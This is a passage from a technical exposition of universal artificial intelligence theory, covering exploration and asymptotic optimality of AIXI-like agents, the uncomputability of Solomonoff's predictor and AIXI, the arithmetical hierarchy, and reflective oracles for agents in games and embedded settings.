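Some of this failure is unavoidable. Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. In their proof, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop taking the second action many times in a row. But in another environment, a long enough run of that action unlocks a reward of 1 per cycle. The policy misses this reward, and its value stays at least 1/4 below the best possible.

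Weak asymptotic optimality is sometimes possible, but never for a deterministic computable policy. A computable environment can run the agent's program to predict its next action and give reward 1 only for other actions, so the agent always gets 0. Among policies that aren't computable, whether a weakly optimal one exists depends on the discount. Lattimore and Hutter constructed one for geometric discounting, and proved that none exists if the reward in cycle $k$ has weight $1/(k(k+1))$. With these weights, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, so exploring far enough ahead takes up too large a fraction of its time.

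### Are the bad machines just contrived?

One reply to the indifference and dogmatic priors is that nobody would choose the machines that produce them. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural and suggest that their results could guide the search for a natural one. One could require short translators in both directions between a proposed machine and a reference machine. This rules out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, since one of its machine's translators needs $m$ bits.

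Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine doesn't clearly rule out the dogmatic prior. One translator takes about four bits when $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The other has to describe the reference machine, $\varepsilon$ and the policy $\pi$, but it may also be short, since a policy like "always press left" takes few bits to describe. Leike and Hutter point out that the requirement only moves the choice to the reference machine, and conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice, and suggest training an approximate predictor or agent on as much data as possible from interesting sources.

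Another option is to restrict the class of environments. AIXI-like agents can be strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states. In these environments, what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can never get permanently stuck. The result requires a mixture over this class alone and a horizon that grows without limit, so that each new round of exploration takes up a smaller fraction of the horizon. If the horizon stays bounded, Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can trap the agent here too. The restriction also gives up what made AIXI attractive, since the designer again has to decide what the agent can learn.

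### Adding exploration

Because AIXI fails by exploring too little, several agents add exploration to it. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, calculates how much information it could expect to gain. If the amount exceeds a threshold, which gradually falls to 0, it explores for an entire effective horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one cycle. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any choice of universal machine if its effective horizon never shrinks and grows more slowly than the number of cycles it has run.

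Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, adds random exploration. The agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for it over an effective horizon, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior above, roughly one draw in eleven would give an environment without the threat. If the agent then pressed the right button and got a reward, that would disprove the threat for good.

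Leike proved that the expected difference between the value of Thompson sampling and the best possible value approaches 0 in every environment in a countable class, without special conditions on the discount. The difference itself need not approach 0, because the agent may keep running experiments that reduce its reward, though less and less often.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments (2019)* introduces an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard. This is possible because Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies. The guarantee requires a computable environment and a bounded horizon. Inq is not computable for the class of all computable environments, and no computable policy can meet the standard there, even if it acts randomly.

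Exploration can greatly reduce an agent's total reward. In an example from Leike, one slot machine pays 0.999 per pull. Of 1,000 other machines, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. Over 1,000 pulls, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and loses 1 compared with someone who knows which machine is best. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and loses about 500.

Pursuing asymptotic optimality can also be fatal. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into hell counts as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent (2020)* makes the same point about traps, from which even the best policy would do just as poorly. BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful.

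A stricter measure is regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the beginning. Suppose one of two buttons leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whichever button it presses first, its regret after $m$ cycles is $m$ in one of the two environments. Leike therefore assumes that the environment lets agents recover from mistakes, and that recovering sacrifices less reward over time. Thompson sampling's average regret per cycle then approaches 0 if the discount weights are positive and never increase, and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

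This makes the dogmatic prior harder to dismiss as a simple error. If the threat is real, AIXI is right to obey. As long as it obeys, it cannot tell whether the threat is real or imaginary. The only decisive test is to disobey, but the agent could then lose all its future rewards, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on the prior.

### Learning returns instead of environments

AIQI, the agent that predicts its future rewards directly, avoids Orseau's result by acting at random in a small fraction of cycles. Kim and Lee proved that it is strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, which means that, with probability 1, the difference between its value and the best possible value eventually stays below any number larger than $\varepsilon$. The designer can't set $\varepsilon$ to 0, because the random actions never stop.

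For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the proof shows that it is enough for AIQI to act at random once in 10,000 cycles, add up rewards over 917 cycles, and round the totals to 10,000 levels. It must also leave at least 1,307 cycles between the totals it learns from in any one sequence. This spacing is longer than 917 cycles because the proof must also cover what the agent would predict along possible futures.

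The main condition is that AIQI's mixture contains a "grain of truth", a predictor that gives the correct probabilities for AIQI's own future rewards. These rewards depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its predictors, so including every ordinary computable predictor doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. Kim and Lee can meet the condition with a stronger model of computation. They also showed that the same kind of random exploration gives a similar guarantee for Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts both its environment and its own actions.

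AIQI has a disadvantage compared with AIXI when it learns from another agent's behavior. If any policy could become optimal after observing the history that the other agent generated, AIXI could too. AIQI might not, because it learns how much reward followed each action under the other agent's policy. A good action may look poor only because the other agent followed it with bad ones.

AIQI's guarantee holds for any prior that meets the condition, but it doesn't limit how long AIQI takes to become near-optimal or protect it from traps. Suppose there are two buttons, one of which leads to hell. With the settings above, AIQI presses that button by chance once in 20,000 cycles on average, even if it has correctly predicted the result.

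## Why neither the predictor nor the agent can be computed

No program can compute $M$ or AIXI, whichever universal machine they are based on. A program can approximate $M$ from below, but nobody can tell how close its estimates are at any given moment. Whether a program can approximate AIXI's actions depends on how one defines the value of a policy and on whether the agent must find the best action or one that is almost as good.

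### Approximating M from below

A computer can approximate $M(x)$ the same way it can approximate the total weight of all programs that halt. It runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total when a program $p$ prints $x$. Every program that prints $x$ does so after finitely many steps, so its weight is eventually included.

Suppose that after a day of computing, programs with a total weight of 0.6 have printed a 0 as their first bit, programs with a total weight of 0.3 have printed a 1, and the rest, with a total weight of 0.1, have printed nothing yet. $M(0)$ is between 0.6 and 0.7. It is exactly 0.6 if none of the remaining programs ever prints a 0 first. But if a five-bit program among them prints a 0 after a trillion steps, the total weight for 0 rises by 1/32. To find the exact value of $M(0)$, we would have to know which programs will never print anything,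 and the halting problem rules out a general method for finding out.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can learn as much as $M$. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963 while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that an inductive method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can meet both requirements.

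Sterkenburg gives a short proof that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. Given a computable predictor, we build the sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we compute the predicted probabilities of 0 and 1 and choose a bit whose probability is at most 1/2. Such a bit always exists because the two probabilities add up to at most 1. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

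For example, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus one, divided by the number of bits so far plus two. If we choose 0 whenever the two bits are equally probable, the construction produces 010101…, and the rule gives the successive bits probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7. The rule predicts this sequence worse than a coin flip would, even though a very short program can print it.

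A better predictor fails on a different sequence. The program for that sequence is the predictor's code plus a short loop, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor.

The same construction shows that $M$ is uncomputable. If $M$ were computable, a program of some length $k$ would print the sequence $z$ that the construction produces from it. This program contributes $2^{-k}$ to the probability of every beginning of $z$. But each bit of $z$ at least halves the probability, so

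$$2^{-k} \;\le\; M(z_{1:n}) \;\le\; 2^{-n}$$

for every $n$, which is false once $n$ is greater than $k$. (If a program can compute the probabilities only to a chosen accuracy, it can always find a bit with probability at most 0.51, and the argument still works.)

### How semimeasures avoid the argument, and where it returns

Sterkenburg compares semimeasures to functions that sometimes give no answer. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ that give an answer for every whole number. The function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$ would be computable and give an answer for every number, but it would differ from every function on the list. So no program can produce this list. A program can list all the computable functions if they are allowed to run forever on some inputs, and this causes no contradiction because $g(n)$ has no value when $f_n(n)$ has none.

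Semimeasures avoid Putnam's argument in a similar way. To choose the next bit of $z$, we must show that one of the two continuations has at most half the probability of the string so far. A program that approximates $M$ from below can confirm that $M(x)$ is greater than a given number, but never that it is at most that number. The construction might therefore never settle on the next bit, so it no longer produces a computable sequence.

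A prediction from $M$ is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and no program can approximate these ratios from below. Suppose one could. We start a sequence by writing 1s. $M$ learns the sequence of all 1s, so the probability of another 1 eventually exceeds 1/2, and the program confirms this after a finite time. We then add a 0, write 1s until the program confirms the same thing again, add another 0, and so on. The result is a computable sequence such as 1110111110110…, so $M$ must learn it. But $M$ gives each of its infinitely many 0s a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction. This proof is Sterkenburg's, and Leike uses it in place of a more complicated one that Leike and Hutter had published earlier.

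The ratios are still limit computable, because the estimates of both totals converge and $M(x)$ is never 0.

Sterkenburg points out that accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate would not give us a universal one among them, because Putnam's argument applies again to machines that can look up the answer to any halting problem. It also applies to every stronger kind of machine defined in this way.

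### The arithmetical hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy measures how far a question is from being computable. It counts how often "there is" and "for all" alternate when we express the question in terms of facts that a program can check. For example, a program halts if there is a number of steps after which it has stopped. Questions that need only one "there is" belong to the level $\Sigma_1$. A program runs forever if it is still running after every number of steps, and questions of this form belong to $\Pi_1$. Turing's question whether a machine prints infinitely many digits belongs to $\Pi_2$: for every $n$, there must be a step by which the machine has printed $n$ digits. In general, a set $A$ belongs to $\Sigma_n$ if

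$$k \in A \iff \exists k_1\, \forall k_2 \cdots Q\,k_n\; S(k, k_1, \ldots, k_n),$$

where a program can check $S$ and the last quantifier $Q$ is "there is" or "for all", depending on $n$. For $\Pi_n$, the formula starts with "for all".

A question that has both a $\Sigma_n$ form and a $\Pi_n$ form belongs to $\Delta_n$. The questions in $\Delta_1$ are those a program can decide. Those in $\Delta_2$ are limit computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Beyond $\Delta_2$, a program needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, even to make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer.

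*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places the predictor and the agent in this hierarchy. A quantity belongs to a level if the question "is it greater than $q$?" belongs to that level for every fraction $q$. $M$ is in $\Sigma_1$ because if $M(x)$ is greater than $q$, the running total eventually exceeds $q$ too.

| Version of M | Probability of a string | Probability of the next bit |
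|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $\Sigma_1$, not computable | $\Delta_2$, not in $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| Normalized $M$ | $\Delta_2$, not in $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ | $\Delta_2$, not in $\Sigma_1$ or $\Pi_1$ |
| $M$ without programs that stop printing | $\Pi_2$, not limit computable | $\Delta_3$, not limit computable |

Normalized $M$ can't be lower semicomputable because its probabilities for all strings of a given length add up to exactly 1. If a program could approximate each probability from below, subtracting the approximations for the other strings from 1 would approximate it from above. Normalized $M$ would then be computable, which Putnam's argument rules out.

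The version in the last row counts only programs that print forever, to avoid the missing probability, but this makes the predictor harder to approximate. Leike proves this for a specially built universal machine. For each $\Pi_2$ question, such as whether a given Turing machine prints infinitely many digits, the universal machine has a program that prints a fixed opening string and then adds a 0 whenever the Turing machine prints another digit. The program counts only if the answer is yes. Anyone who could approximate the resulting probabilities in the limit could therefore answer every $\Pi_2$ question in the limit, which is impossible.

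### No universal machine makes AIXI computable

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable resembles Putnam's, with actions in place of predictions. If AIXI were computable, a computable environment $\mu$ could run AIXI's program and compare its actions with the agent's. Suppose $\mu$ gives a reward of 0 until the agent first deviates from what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after.

As in Orseau's argument about exploration, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value approaches 0, while the weight of $\mu$ never falls below its initial value $w_\mu$. Deviating from that policy would be worth 1 in $\mu$, so AIXI must value deviating at $w_\mu$ or more. If $w_\mu$ is 0.001, for example, AIXI would have to deviate once it valued its own policy at less than 0.001. This is a contradiction, because AIXI always follows its own policy, so AIXI is not computable. Leike and Hutter's proof works for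 every universal machine, but it depends on an environment that can run the agent, a difficulty that later work addresses with reflective oracles.

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, some program contains a lookup table of AIXI's actions, but no program can take the lifetime as input and produce the right actions for every lifetime.

### Ties between actions

An agent that can only approximate values may be unable to settle on an action. Suppose the estimated values of actions A and B are 0.5001 and 0.4999, and later the other way round. If the true values differ by 0.01, the estimates will eventually stay in the right order. If the true values are exactly equal, the order may keep changing forever. Either action would then be fine, but the agent may not be able to detect the tie with any finite amount of computation.

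Leike constructs an environment that shows how difficult it can be to find the best action. Action B leads to a reward of 1 forever. Action A leads to the same expected reward if each of infinitely many searches succeeds, and to less if any of them fails. An agent that always finds the best action and takes A in a tie would therefore choose A exactly when all the searches succeed. Whether they all succeed is a $\Pi_2$ question, so computing the agent's choice would answer it.

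Ties between actions are a problem even if the environment is computable and known to the agent. Finding an exactly optimal action is then limit computable, whereas an ordinary program can find an action whose value is within any chosen $\varepsilon$ of the best. It only has to plan far enough ahead that the remaining rewards hardly matter.

Accepting a small loss also solves the problem for agents that approximate their values in the limit. For instance, the agent's program could keep its current choice until another action's estimated value is more than 0.01 higher. Once the estimates have nearly converged, each switch brings a real improvement, so there can be only finitely many switches. The action that remains is within 0.01 of the best. Small losses can add up over successive cycles, so the margin has to shrink each cycle, for example by half. A policy is $\varepsilon$-optimal if its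 value is always less than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible value. Leike and Hutter add that $\varepsilon$ can approach 0 over time at any computable rate.

### Environments that stop

The other obstacle arises when AIXI has an infinite horizon. Some of the programs it considers stop producing percepts, and there are two ways to count the rewards they gave before stopping. Hutter's 2005 book uses the iterative value, which calculates the total reward up to cycle $m$ and then lets $m$ grow:

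$$V^{\text{iter}} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_t\ldots e_m}\nu(e_t\ldots e_m)\,\bigl(\gamma_t r_t+\cdots+\gamma_m r_m\bigr).$$

The recursive value adds up the expected rewards of the individual cycles:

$$V^{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\;\sum_{e_t\ldots e_k}\nu(e_t\ldots e_k)\,\gamma_k r_k.$$

Here $t$ is the current cycle, $\gamma_k$ is the discount weight of cycle $k$, and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum of the weights from $t$ onwards. The probability $\nu(e_t\ldots e_k)$ is conditional on the history and on the agent's actions.

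Like the AIXI formula, the iterative value counts a reward only if the environment is still running in cycle $m$, but $m$ now grows without limit. In effect, the agent ignores every reward from an environment that will eventually stop. The recursive value counts a reward if the environment lasts long enough to give it. The two values are equal if the environment never stops.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the iterative value leads to a bad decision. Action A gives a reward of 1, and then the environment stops. Action B gives a reward of 0.01, and the environment continues forever without further reward. The iterative value of A is 0, so the agent takes B and gets 0.01 instead of 1.

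The iterative value is also harder to approximate. Increasing $m$ can reduce the sum, because an environment that was still running in cycle 1,000 may stop in cycle 1,001. Finding the limit would require knowing which environments run forever. With the recursive value, further cycles never reduce the sum if rewards are never negative, so a program can approximate the sum from below. The value itself, which is this sum divided by the probability of the history and by $\Gamma_t$, is limit computable.

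### Which versions of AIXI are limit computable

The table gives Leike and Hutter's results. The first level in each cell is an upper limit on how uncomputable the agent is, and the second is a lower limit. For example, "$\Pi_2$-hard" means that the agent's choices would reveal the answer to any $\Pi_2$ question. The proofs of these lower limits use specially constructed universal machines.

| Value and horizon | Exactly optimal AIXI | $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI |
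|---|---|---|
| Iterative, infinite horizon | $\Delta_4$, $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_3$, $\Pi_2$-hard |
| Iterative, finite lifetime | $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$, $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| Recursive, finite or infinite horizon | $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$, $\Sigma_1$-hard |

With the recursive value, a limit-computable agent with an infinite horizon can thus come as close to AIXI's value as one likes, whichever universal machine is used. With the iterative value and an infinite horizon, even the $\varepsilon$-optimal agent is not limit computable on some machines.

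Leike and Hutter state without qualification in their abstract that AIXI is not limit computable, but they prove this only for the iterative value with an infinite horizon, and only for certain machines. In the other two rows, exactly optimal AIXI is uncomputable and is in $\Delta_3$. These results leave open whether it is limit computable in those cases.

The $\varepsilon$-optimal agent can still be uncomputable. Leike and Hutter build a mixture in which an environment $\nu$ has weight 1/2 and an ordinary universal mixture has weight 1/8. At some point, $\nu$ gives the agent a number $n$. If the agent takes action A, it gets a reward of 1/2 forever. If it takes action B, $\nu$ runs the $n$th program and gives a reward of 1 forever once that program has halted. If the program never halts, the agent receives no more percepts. B is better if the program halts and A is better if it doesn't,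 by at least 1/8 in either case. Any policy within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore choose B exactly when the program halts, so no program can compute such a policy.

These results also qualify Hutter's 2003 statement that AIXI's action is "still approximable" by a series of outputs that converges to the exact action, although "we can never be sure whether we have already reached it". Hutter was considering a finite horizon, where approximations from below are enough to rank the actions. If one action is better than all the others, the series converges to it. If several actions tie for the best, the series may alternate between them forever, although from some point on it contains only optimal actions. The statement does not carry over to an infinite horizon with the iterative value. Hutter also considered such slow convergence to be of no direct practical use, but estimates from below never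 overstate a value, which becomes important for AIXItl.

### Does limit computability help?

Leike and Hutter argue that a perfect agent must be limit computable, because otherwise it "would be useless to guide practical research". A limit-computable quantity has an anytime algorithm, a program that one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer.

By this standard, $\varepsilon$-optimal AIXI with the recursive value is an acceptable ideal. Leike found another candidate by replacing the exactly optimal policies in BayesExp with nearly optimal ones. The resulting agent is limit computable. Unlike AIXI, it is also weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its effective horizon grows slowly enough.

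Sterkenburg doubts that limit computability makes an ideal attainable. Someone who uses $M$ to predict the weather has to stop the approximation at some point each day to announce a forecast. Suppose they run it for a million steps on the first day and double the number every day. This rule is computable, so the resulting predictor is too, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence that it never learns. The same is true of any other computable stopping rule. An uncomputable rule might avoid the problem, but nobody could follow it.

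This objection shows that no program people can run is a universal predictor. Limit computability means that each forecast will become accurate if the computation runs long enough, but no computable schedule gives every forecast enough time on every computable sequence.

Longer computations can still be useful. An approximation that includes all programs up to a certain length and running time can learn the sequences those programs print. The sequences it can't learn need longer programs or more time.

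Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems, and one could try to approximate it as closely as resources allow. Sterkenburg replies that this advice gives little guidance. For any computable prediction method, we can define a universal machine on which that method is the only one that fits within the chosen limits on length and time. Even a bad method can therefore count as an approximation of $M$.

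Sterkenburg also cites a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth described in 2023. Defenders of Solomonoff's theory often answer the objection that it is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations. They answer the objection that its predictions depend on the programming language by saying that the differences disappear in the limit. But they can't give both answers, because two computable approximations based on different languages may disagree forever, even when the data come from a computable source.

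## When the agent is not among the programs it considers

AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, but AIXI itself is harder to compute. A world that contains AIXI, or another agent like it, may therefore be missing from the hypotheses. If it is, the theorems about learning don't apply. One proposed remedy is for the agent to predict its own actions along with its percepts. Another is to give agents and environments a shared oracle that can answer questions about all of them.

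In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A real agent's computations, however, are part of the world and obey its physical laws.

### A grain of truth

The convergence theorems apply only if the true environment has a positive prior weight, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. They proved that if every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The grain-of-truth problem is to find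 a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who expect their opponents' strategies to come from that class.

Leike gives a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that contains the best response to an opponent from the same class. In each cycle, both players get 3/4 if they cooperate and 1/4 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed cycle, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who expects such an opponent has no reason to cooperate after either side has defected. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect first, so the best strategy is also in the class.

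Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property. After both players have defected, a patient player may now want to offer cooperation again. A player that does so loses 1/4 per cycle if the opponent keeps defecting and gains 1/2 per cycle if cooperation resumes. But no strategy in the enlarged class makes such an offer. Leike notes that this is typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

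### Two AIXI agents playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets a reward of 1 if the choices match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If both players are AIXI agents that repeat the game forever, the first agent's environment consists of the payoff rule and the second agent.

No program can compute the second agent's choices, for the same reason that AIXI is uncomputable in general. If one could, a computable opponent could run it and match every choice until the agent deviated from the program's output. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a deterministic, lower semicomputable environment that never stops must be computable. Therefore, neither agent's hypotheses include its actual environment.

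Adding the missing environments to both agents' hypotheses would not be enough. Suppose both agents know the rules, plan one cycle ahead and always choose deterministically. If each learned to predict the other, the first would match every choice while the second would avoid every match, which is impossible.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

AIXI takes its actions as given and predicts only percepts. Hutter had mentioned an alternative in which the universal prior covers both, and Wyeth and Hutter analyse it under the name joint AIXI. Joint AIXI treats the whole history of actions and percepts as one sequence. After history $h$ and action $a$, it gives percept $e$ the probability

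$$\frac{M(hae)}{M(ha)}.$$

A hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions correctly. Suppose two hypotheses have weight 1/2 each. Under the first, the agent presses the left button with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it presses. Under the second, it presses left with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. Pressing left would raise the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, so joint AIXI expects a reward of 0.9 from the left button and 0.1 from the right. AIXI would expect 0.5 from either. Joint AIXI follows a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world.

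Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the reward. If actions and rewards alternate, every even bit repeats the bit before it, and the ordinary predictor can fail on such sequences. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that for some sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to all the correct rewards together approaches 0. By contrast, AIXI's mixture always gives them at least the weight it assigns to this environment.

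Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes this failure. If an environment in AIXI's class is deterministic and never stops, the predicted probability of the correct percept then approaches 1, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether this also holds for random environments.

These results don't show whether joint AIXI would act well. The harmful sequence was constructed to defeat the predictor, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case because joint AIXI's choices, like AIXI's, come from a process outside its own hypotheses. Predicting actions therefore doesn't by itself give the agent a grain of truth, and it doesn't make the agent easier to compute.

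### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

A halting oracle would let an agent predict ordinary programs, but not other agents that use the same oracle. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) define an oracle that can be asked whether a machine $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, even if $T$ consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

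A machine can ask the oracle whether the machine itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the machine would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. If the machine asks about 0.7 instead, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.3.

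Two players of matching pennies who know each other's code face a similar problem. If each runs the other's program, neither program ever finishes. Each can instead ask the oracle whether the other is more likely to choose heads. If the first player, who wins by matching, chose heads with probability above 1/2, the second, who wins by mismatching, would always choose tails. The first would then always choose tails too, which is a contradiction. A probability below 1/2 leads to a contradiction in the same way. So both must choose heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

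Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that use such an oracle to maximize their expected reward always play a Nash equilibrium. If a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. For example, if two people want to meet at one of two places, they may both go to the first place with one oracle and both go to the second with another.

The oracle also handles machines that may never stop. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle chooses a value between 0.5 and 0.8 and answers as if that were the probability of a 1. This divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs. Anyone with access to the oracle can estimate the chosen value by repeatedly halving the interval, and ten questions are enough to find it to within about a thousandth.

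Ties between actions are no longer an obstacle either. If two actions have values $v_1$ and $v_0$ between 0 and 1, an agent can describe a machine that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12(v_1-v_0+1)$$

and ask whether this exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but either action is then optimal.

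### Learning to play against other learners

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. The class of strategies it uses contains every strategy that a machine with access to one fixed reflective oracle can compute. This class includes all computable strategies and a mixture that dominates the class. It also includes a best strategy for a player who uses this mixture to predict the other players, because the oracle can compare the values of the player's actions.

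Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. If the players know the rules of a repeated game, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current cycle end up choosing each side about half the time. Earlier work by Dean Foster and Peyton Young had suggested that this was impossible. They showed that if small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, change the rewards, rational players almost never face an exact tie, so they don't randomize and they fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this result because their class is countable, so the rewards can't take arbitrary real values, and because the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

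If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth isn't enough, because a dogmatic prior can still keep a Bayesian agent from exploring. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, and prove that each player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply with probability approaching 1. The players don't need to know at the start that other players exist.

The main weakness is that all players must use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. A single agent that uses one oracle to predict both itself and its environment requires a weaker assumption, because the environment doesn't have to use the oracle as long as it belongs to the class.

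### Learning an environment whatever the actions

A reflective oracle also improves pure prediction. With it, the universal predictor learns any computable rule that covers only some of the bits, even if the other bits follow no computable rule. Kusum derives a limit on the expected total squared error on the bits that the rule covers:

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,(k + C),$$

where $k$ is the length of the rule's program and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule. Apart from the constant, this is the same limit as if the rule covered the whole sequence.

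The rule may be random, and it may give only a range of probabilities. Suppose it puts the probability of rain after a cloudy day between 0.2 and 0.4 and doesn't cover other days. The predictor's forecasts for days after cloudy ones then approach this range, whatever determines the rest of the weather. If the uncovered bits are an agent's actions and the covered bits are its percepts, this result applies to the copying environment that defeats joint AIXI and to computable random environments. Kusum notes that the question about random rules remains open for the ordinary predictor.

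Kusum also constructs a universal predictor from whose probabilities one can compute every hypothesis in its class. Its forecasts after certain histories, each a run of 1s followed by a 0, encode the probabilities of the other hypotheses. For example, a forecast of $1/3 + 0.6/3$, or about 0.533, encodes a probability of 0.6. Any sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so every string keeps at least a third of its original probability and the predictor remains universal.

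### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* combines the idea behind joint AIXI with a reflective oracle. Its agents consider whole universes, each specifying the agent's behavior and everything else. The oracle provides the grain of truth that joint AIXI lacks, so the agents' predictions of themselves and each other are consistent.

Such agents may cooperate where a Nash equilibrium requires defection. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above believes with probability $s$ that its opponent will make the same choice it does. It expects $\tfrac34 s$ from cooperating and $1-\tfrac34 s$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $s$ is greater than 2/3. If the opponent is an exact copy, $s$ is 1. Someone who evaluates actions only by what they cause would still defect, because the agent's choice doesn't cause its copy's choice. The result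 therefore depends on accepting evidential decision theory.

The universal prior gives more weight to universes whose agents resemble each other. Suppose an agent's program has 10,000 bits, and an instruction to run it a second time takes 50. Two copies need 10,050 bits, while two particular unrelated agents of this size need about 20,000. The universe with the copies therefore has roughly $2^{9{,}950}$ times the weight of the universe with the unrelated agents. Similarity here means how well two programs compress together, so the programming language also affects which agents count as similar.

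The agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs about how its actions relate to the others' actions. This is weaker than an equilibrium based on the true relations. The paper compares its agents to current AI systems that use one model to predict both their inputs and their own outputs, but those systems have neither a universal prior nor an oracle.

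### How close the oracle comes to computation

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes to a question about the machine's output, and then always output the opposite of the more likely answer. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to answer correctly, which contradicts how the machine was defined.

However, Leike proved that some reflective oracles are limit computable. The proof uses an algorithm that lists all possible questions and searches for consistent answers. At stage $k$, it tries tables that give the probability of a yes to each of the first $k$ questions, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the machines in these questions for $k$ steps and rejects a table if the results contradict it. If a table has no consistent extension at the next stage, the algorithm goes back and tries another.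 It returns to each stage only finitely often, so the answers converge. But the number of possible tables grows from 729 at stage 3 to about $10^{30}$ at stage 10, and nobody can tell in general when an answer is final.

A version of AIXI that uses such an oracle is both limit computable and exactly optimal. For ordinary AIXI with an infinite horizon, limit computability is known only for policies slightly worse than the best. Wyeth and Hutter therefore think the reflective version suggests an effective way to approximate AIXI, though they see its unlimited use of computation as a serious drawback. Sterkenburg's objection to limit computability still applies, since anyone who uses the search has to stop it at some point.

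A designer who wanted to avoid choosing a representation now has to choose a reflective oracle as well as a universal machine. Reflective oracles can differ in how they distribute the missing probability of non-halting machines, and Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability measure is computable with some reflective oracle. The class includes all computable measures whichever oracle the designer picks, but the choice of oracle determines which uncomputable measures it includes.

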